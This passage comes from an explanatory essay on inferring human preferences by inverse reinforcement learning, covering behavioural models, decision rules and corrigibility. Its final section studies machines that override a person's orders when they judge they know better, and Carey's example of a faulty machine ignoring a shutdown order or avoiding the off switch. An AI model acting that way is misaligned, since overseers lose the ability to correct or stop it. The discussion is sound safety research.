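After that, the observer can test real people on tasks with known rewards, though the difficulties about money and boredom described earlier still apply. He can also check his predictions in new conditions. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses simulations that show why this check is useful. The researchers inferred rewards from simulated experts in a varied set of environments, planned with those rewards in 1,000 new environments, and recorded the largest loss in any of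 them. The largest loss was 0.24 for rewards inferred in a single environment and 0.20 for copying the expert's behaviour in one environment. The behavioural model was exactly right, so the inferred rewards did worse than imitation only because one environment left too much about the rewards undetermined.

### Whether the advice changes

In an earlier example, a woman was indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a reward $R$ after 100 steps, and someone offered her a choice between 3 now and $R$ after 20 steps. An observer who assumes a discount factor of $\gamma$ infers that $R = \gamma^{-100}$, so he thinks waiting is worth

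$$\gamma^{-100} \times \gamma^{20} = \gamma^{-80}.$$

This falls as $\gamma$ rises and equals 3 at about 0.986, so he only needs to know which side of 0.986 her discount factor is on. If the offer were 1.5 now, he would advise her to wait if her discount factor were anywhere below about 0.995. With the same uncertainty about her patience, he can't advise her when the offer is 3 but can when it is 1.5, which is why he should write down the decision first.

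He should also vary his assumptions together. Suppose he starts with a discount factor of 0.99 and assumes she was certain that $R$ would arrive. If he changes only the discount factor, to 0.988, waiting is worth 2.63. If he instead assumes she thought $R$ had an 80 per cent chance of arriving after 100 steps, he infers a larger $R$, and waiting is worth 2.79 now that the reward is certain. Neither change alone alters his advice to take the 3. But if he makes both changes, waiting is worth 3.28, and he should tell her to wait.

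Advice that stays the same under every model an analyst tries can still be wrong, because the models may all share a mistake. If none of them includes the possibility that a shopper overlooked the cheaper peanuts, they will all imply that she prefers the expensive ones.

### A falling estimate of consistency

The observer can sometimes tell that a model is failing while he is still collecting data. Suppose a woman has a choice of three trains. Train A takes 30 minutes and costs £10, train B takes 40 minutes and costs £20, and train C takes 50 minutes and costs £30. She takes train B every day because it has a quiet carriage, but the observer considers only time and cost. If she dislikes spending time and money, A is best, and if she likes spending them, C is best. No weights make B the single best choice. If $v$ is the amount by which A beats B, the exponential rule gives

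$$P(B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta v} + e^{-\beta v}},$$

which is never more than one third. It reaches one third only when $\beta v = 0$, so the best explanation he can find is that she picks trains at random, although she is perfectly consistent.

Andreea Bobu and colleagues use a falling estimate of $\beta$ as a warning. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee, and its owner pushes the arm away from her laptop. If the robot's reward function has no term for laptops and the robot assumes a fixed $\beta$, it has to attribute the push to something else, such as a wish to keep cups close to the floor. Bobu and colleagues' robot instead estimates $\beta$, her consistency, from the push. If no reward function it considers makes the push look sensible, the estimate of $\beta$ falls, so the robot changes its estimate of her rewards less.

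A low $\beta$ may also mean that she really is erratic. On the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan asked Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist who has studied this problem, whether a machine could tell an irrational person from one who knows something the machine can't observe. Hadfield-Menell thought that in at least some cases it couldn't. Regular behaviour suggests that she isn't erratic, since someone who chose trains at random would sometimes take A or C. But the observer gets no warning when a wrong reward function fits well. An observer who thought the student with 99 days of boring work enjoyed boredom would see a high $\beta$ until the last day.

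### Observing people where the explanations disagree

When two explanations fit all the data so far, the observer should look for a situation in which they predict different actions. Before the council diverted the north path, he could not tell from any number of walks whether the woman's reward function was $R_1$, under which she slightly prefers the south path, or $R_2$, under which she loves the north path and hates leaving the café. Suppose he thinks the two equally likely and knows that the rewards belong to the paths themselves. After the diversion, she goes north 27 per cent of the time under $R_1$ and almost always under $R_2$. Seeing her walk north once raises his probability for $R_2$ to 79 per cent, and seeing her walk south once reduces it to almost zero.

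Amin and Singh proved in 2016 that an observer who can set the dynamics needs only a small, logarithmic number of experiments to recover the reward function of a person who chooses optimally, as fully as theory allows. The observer might, for example, offer her a choice between B for certain and a gamble between A, which she likes best, and C, which she likes least. Her answer shows whether B is worth more or less to her than the gamble. If the observer sets the chance of A in each new gamble to halve the remaining range of possible values for B, ten answers determine B's value to within about a thousandth of the difference in value between C and A. But real people often misjudge probabilities, so the questions that are most informative under a model of optimal choice may be ones where that model is badly wrong.

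Most observers have only a limited set of environments to choose from. The method in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* first tries each available environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the rewards. It then repeatedly picks the one where behaviour depends most on the parts of the reward function that are still uncertain. In a test with 100 mazes, a version that skipped the first stage did as well with about 20 demonstrations as a method that took the mazes in turn did with 100. The version that skipped the first stage often picked mazes with no route to any goal. In such a maze the simulated person wanders evenly, which shows that none of the squares she can reach is better than the others.

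This method resolves ambiguity about rewards, but it can't correct a wrong behavioural model. It also can't reveal parts of the reward function that don't affect behaviour in any of the available environments.

An observer who doubts the behavioural model can choose situations that test it. Dubey and colleagues ranked their trees by how much they expected each to reveal about planning and memory. Deeper trees generally revealed more in total, but shallower trees often revealed more per click, so the best choice depends partly on how much of people's time the researcher can use. All their evidence came from simulated people who followed the assumed model of planning, and they have not yet shown that the chosen trees work as well with real people.

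### Combining different kinds of evidence

People also reveal their preferences by correcting a machine or answering its questions. Jeon, Milli and Dragan proposed in 2020 that we can model corrections and answers, like demonstrations, as choices. When a woman demonstrates a route, she chooses among the routes she could take. When she pushes a robot's arm, she chooses among possible pushes, each of which stands for the movement it would cause. When she says which of two routes is better, she chooses between two answers. The exponential rule then turns each choice into evidence about the same reward function.

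The observer still needs a separate behavioural model for each kind of evidence. He has to specify what options the person had, what each option stands for and how consistently she chooses. Her consistency may differ between kinds of evidence, as it did in Ghosal and colleagues' grid experiment.

He also has to consider whether the mistakes have a common cause. Suppose a demonstration and an answer each favour route A over route B, and either alone would make him 73 per cent sure. If their mistakes are independent, together they make him 88 per cent sure. If the mistakes both come from the same out-of-date mental map, he should remain 73 per cent sure. When a demonstration and an answer disagree, he at least learns that one may be mistaken and that he should find out why.

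People may also act differently when they know a machine is learning from them. Hadfield-Menell points out that ordinary IRL assumes they don't know. In a practice maze where nothing is at stake, a woman might use her moves as a code, for instance by walking first to the square she likes best and then to the second best. This can communicate far more than an ordinary demonstration if the machine interprets the code correctly. If it doesn't, there is no limit to how bad the result can be, and the machine may even pursue the opposite of what she wants. An ordinary demonstration is safer because it relies mainly on people's tendency to do things they want to do.

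### Claiming less

The observer can keep every reward function that the data allow, rather than looking for just one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does this for people who make mistakes. For each person, the observer states an upper limit on how much they lose by not acting optimally. The observer then keeps only the reward functions under which nobody loses more than their limit.

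Suppose a commuter takes the bus instead of the train, and the observer is confident that her habits and mistakes leave her worse off by at most the equivalent of five minutes a day. Then the train could be up to five minutes better for her than the bus, but no more, so he can't tell which she prefers. If the train becomes ten minutes slower, he can conclude that the bus is at least five minutes better for her. He doesn't need to know her exact reward function, or whether she is forgetful, impatient or set in her ways.

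Kim and colleagues tested their method on a grid with 20 shortcuts and up to 20 simulated demonstrators, each of whom knew only one shortcut. They measured how far the truly best policy fell short of the optimum under the inferred rewards, so a perfect score is 0. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, their method's score fell from 0.39 to 0.04, while a maximum entropy method's score stayed at about 0.55. Most demonstrators walked past any given shortcut, which the maximum entropy method treated as evidence about what they wanted, while Kim and colleagues' method allowed that it might be a mistake.

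The method's weak point is that the observer has to supply the limit. If he sets it too high, almost every reward function remains, and if he sets it too low, he may rule out the true one. He may not notice the second error, because a reward function that gives every step the same reward makes all behaviour optimal and so is never ruled out. Kim and colleagues also picked one of the remaining reward functions, the one that put the demonstrators furthest ahead of a policy assumed to be much worse. This adds an assumption, which an observer who only needs to compare two options may be able to avoid by checking whether all the remaining reward functions rank them the same way.

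In 2009 the economists Bernheim and Rangel proposed another kind of weaker claim, which uses people's choices directly, without a model of the process that produced them. Roughly, one option is better for someone than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. The observer may leave out choices made under conditions that give good reason to distrust them, such as when the chooser misunderstood the options.

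This rule gives no ranking for the woman who chooses fruit in the shop and chocolates at parties, as long as both kinds of choice count. With good evidence that she can't pay proper attention to what she eats at parties, the observer can leave out those choices and rank fruit above chocolates. The observer also wouldn't count the walk to the closed café as evidence that the woman likes walks, because she didn't know the café was closed. The rule avoids much of the modelling but still needs a normative assumption about which conditions are sound. It may also leave many options unranked, including some that a helper has to choose between.

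### When the models recommend different actions

Suppose a woman joined a gym but rarely goes, and an assistant must either renew her membership (option X) or cancel it (option Y). The table gives three models of her behaviour, the probability the assistant assigns to each, and how much better off she would be with X than with Y if that model were right.

| Behavioural model | Probability | Advantage of X |
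|---|---|---|
| She wants to exercise but puts it off | 0.5 | 2 |
| She wants to exercise but forgets | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| She does what she wants, and dislikes the gym | 0.2 | −4 |

On average, X is better by

$$0.5 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times (-4) = 0.35,$$

so an assistant that goes by the average renews. If it wants to avoid the worst mistake, it cancels, because a wrong renewal could cost her 4 and a wrong cancellation at most 2.

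Neither rule is entirely satisfactory. The average depends on probabilities that the assistant can hardly know precisely. If the assistant raises the third model's probability from 20 to 27 per cent and reduces the other two in proportion, cancelling becomes the better choice on average. The worst-case rule ignores the probabilities, so an assistant following it would cancel even if the third model had a one-in-a-million chance of being right.

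The assistant would do better than always renewing or always cancelling if it could learn which model is right. It would then renew under the first two and cancel under the third, for an average gain over cancelling of $1 + 0.15 + 0 = 1.15$. This is 0.8 more than it gets by always renewing, so it should be willing to accept a loss of up to 0.8 in her reward to find out. A test that detects the third model correctly 80 per cent of the time, and gives a false alarm 20 per cent of the time, is worth 0.41. A test that only distinguishes putting things off from forgetting is worth nothing for this decision, because the assistant would renew in both cases.

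The calculation also assumes that a reward of 1 means the same thing under all three models, but inferred rewards often have no natural unit. If the assistant had assumed a $\beta$ of 2 in the third model, it would have inferred a disadvantage of 2 instead of 4, and the average would favour renewing by 0.75. The assistant needs a common unit, such as an amount of money that she values equally under every model.

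### Machines that defer

The assistant could also ask the person. Hadfield-Menell and others have studied this in assistance games, where a person and a machine both aim to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows them. In the simplest version, the off-switch game, the machine can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the person either allow it or switch the machine off. The machine has a reason to defer to the person if it is uncertain whether the action is good and her response helps show whether it is.

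Suppose cancelling replaces switching off. If the woman always knows which option is better for her, asking is worth the same 0.8 as learning the right model. If she gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, asking gives an average gain over cancelling of $1.15 - 1.95e$. Asking is then better than renewing without asking if $e$ is below about 41 per cent. Above that, an assistant that trusts its own calculation does better to ignore her.

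In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compare a robot that always obeys with one that infers what a person wants from her orders and then does what seems best. They prove that if the inferring robot knows how she makes mistakes and starts with a correct prior, it does at least as well on average as the obedient one, and strictly better if she ever makes mistakes. As it learns more, it obeys less, until it follows her orders only when they are the best ones.

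These results depend on the machine's model being right. Suppose the assistant's list leaves out the third model, in which the woman dislikes the gym. The assistant gives the other two models probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375 and calculates that renewing is better by 1.44. If it expects her to answer wrongly 10 per cent of the time, asking seems to be worth only 1.29, so it renews without asking. If she does dislike the gym, she loses 4. If she objected, the assistant would treat her objection as a mistake and ignore it.

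Milli and colleagues found the same problem in simulations where the robot's model left out some of the features that mattered to the person. The robot was less obedient than it should have been, and sometimes it would have done better to obey every order. In the interview, Hadfield-Menell described such a machine as "confidently wrong". A machine whose model included only time and cost would refuse to book train B even the first time the woman asked for it.

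Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which the machine's reward function has a sign error. The machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. In one case out of ten, the error makes the machine value the bad outcome at 54 instead of −50. It then prefers the risky action whatever it learns from her, so it ignores her order to shut down. The outcome is bad and the machine is faulty 5 per cent of the time, which contributes −2.5 to the average. Even if the machine earned 2 in every other case, the average would be −0.6. The error is in the reward function, not the behavioural model, but Carey notes that a wrong prior or discount rate can cause similar problems.

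Milli and colleagues reply partly by changing how the robot learns. If it acts on the single set of weights that best fits her orders, a wrong belief about her consistency doesn't change what it does. If it considers too many features, it errs towards obedience, so designers should prefer too many features to too few. They also show that such a robot should almost always obey the first order, so if it is about to refuse that order, it can conclude that it is missing a feature and obey. This check would work for the woman on train B. In another of their checks, the robot obeys for a while and then tests how well its model predicts her orders. Carey answers that a machine that checks for some kinds of error is still exposed to others. The second check also relies on good predictions, which don't show that the robot knows what she wants.

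Carey prefers to build in a rule that the machine always obeys an order to shut down. In his example this raises the average to 0.9, and it relies on one small piece of code instead of the machine's whole understanding of human preferences. But a faulty machine that takes the rule into account may avoid situations where it could receive the order. Carey tries giving the machine a large reward for shutting down, but then it shuts down even when it is working properly. He also tries giving it exactly the reward it would have received by continuing. This works if avoiding the off switch reduces the machine's reward, but fails if avoiding the switch increases the reward even slightly.

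Hadfield-Menell thinks the right amount of deference depends on how well the designers have identified what matters. A self-driving car, for example, shouldn't wait for instructions from a passenger who hasn't been watching the road. Where the designers are less sure, he thinks the machine should simply defer, at least for a long initial period. He regards assistance games mainly as a tool for analysis, and doesn't claim that building today's systems this way would make very powerful machines safe. Filan pointed out that a machine that has learned everything it can from someone's behaviour no longer has this reason to defer to her. Making the machine permanently less certain would keep it deferential, but *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that too much uncertainty makes it perform badly.

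*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes making a machine's deference independent of the reward it infers. It argues that no machine that maximises a single expected total of rewards can meet a standard set of five conditions for accepting correction in every environment that has an off switch and a way to tamper with its rewards. The paper instead gives the machine several reward functions in order of priority, and the machine considers the task only after satisfying those about safety. Such a machine wouldn't need a correct model of the woman to obey when she tells it to stop, but it would still need one to know whether to renew her membership.
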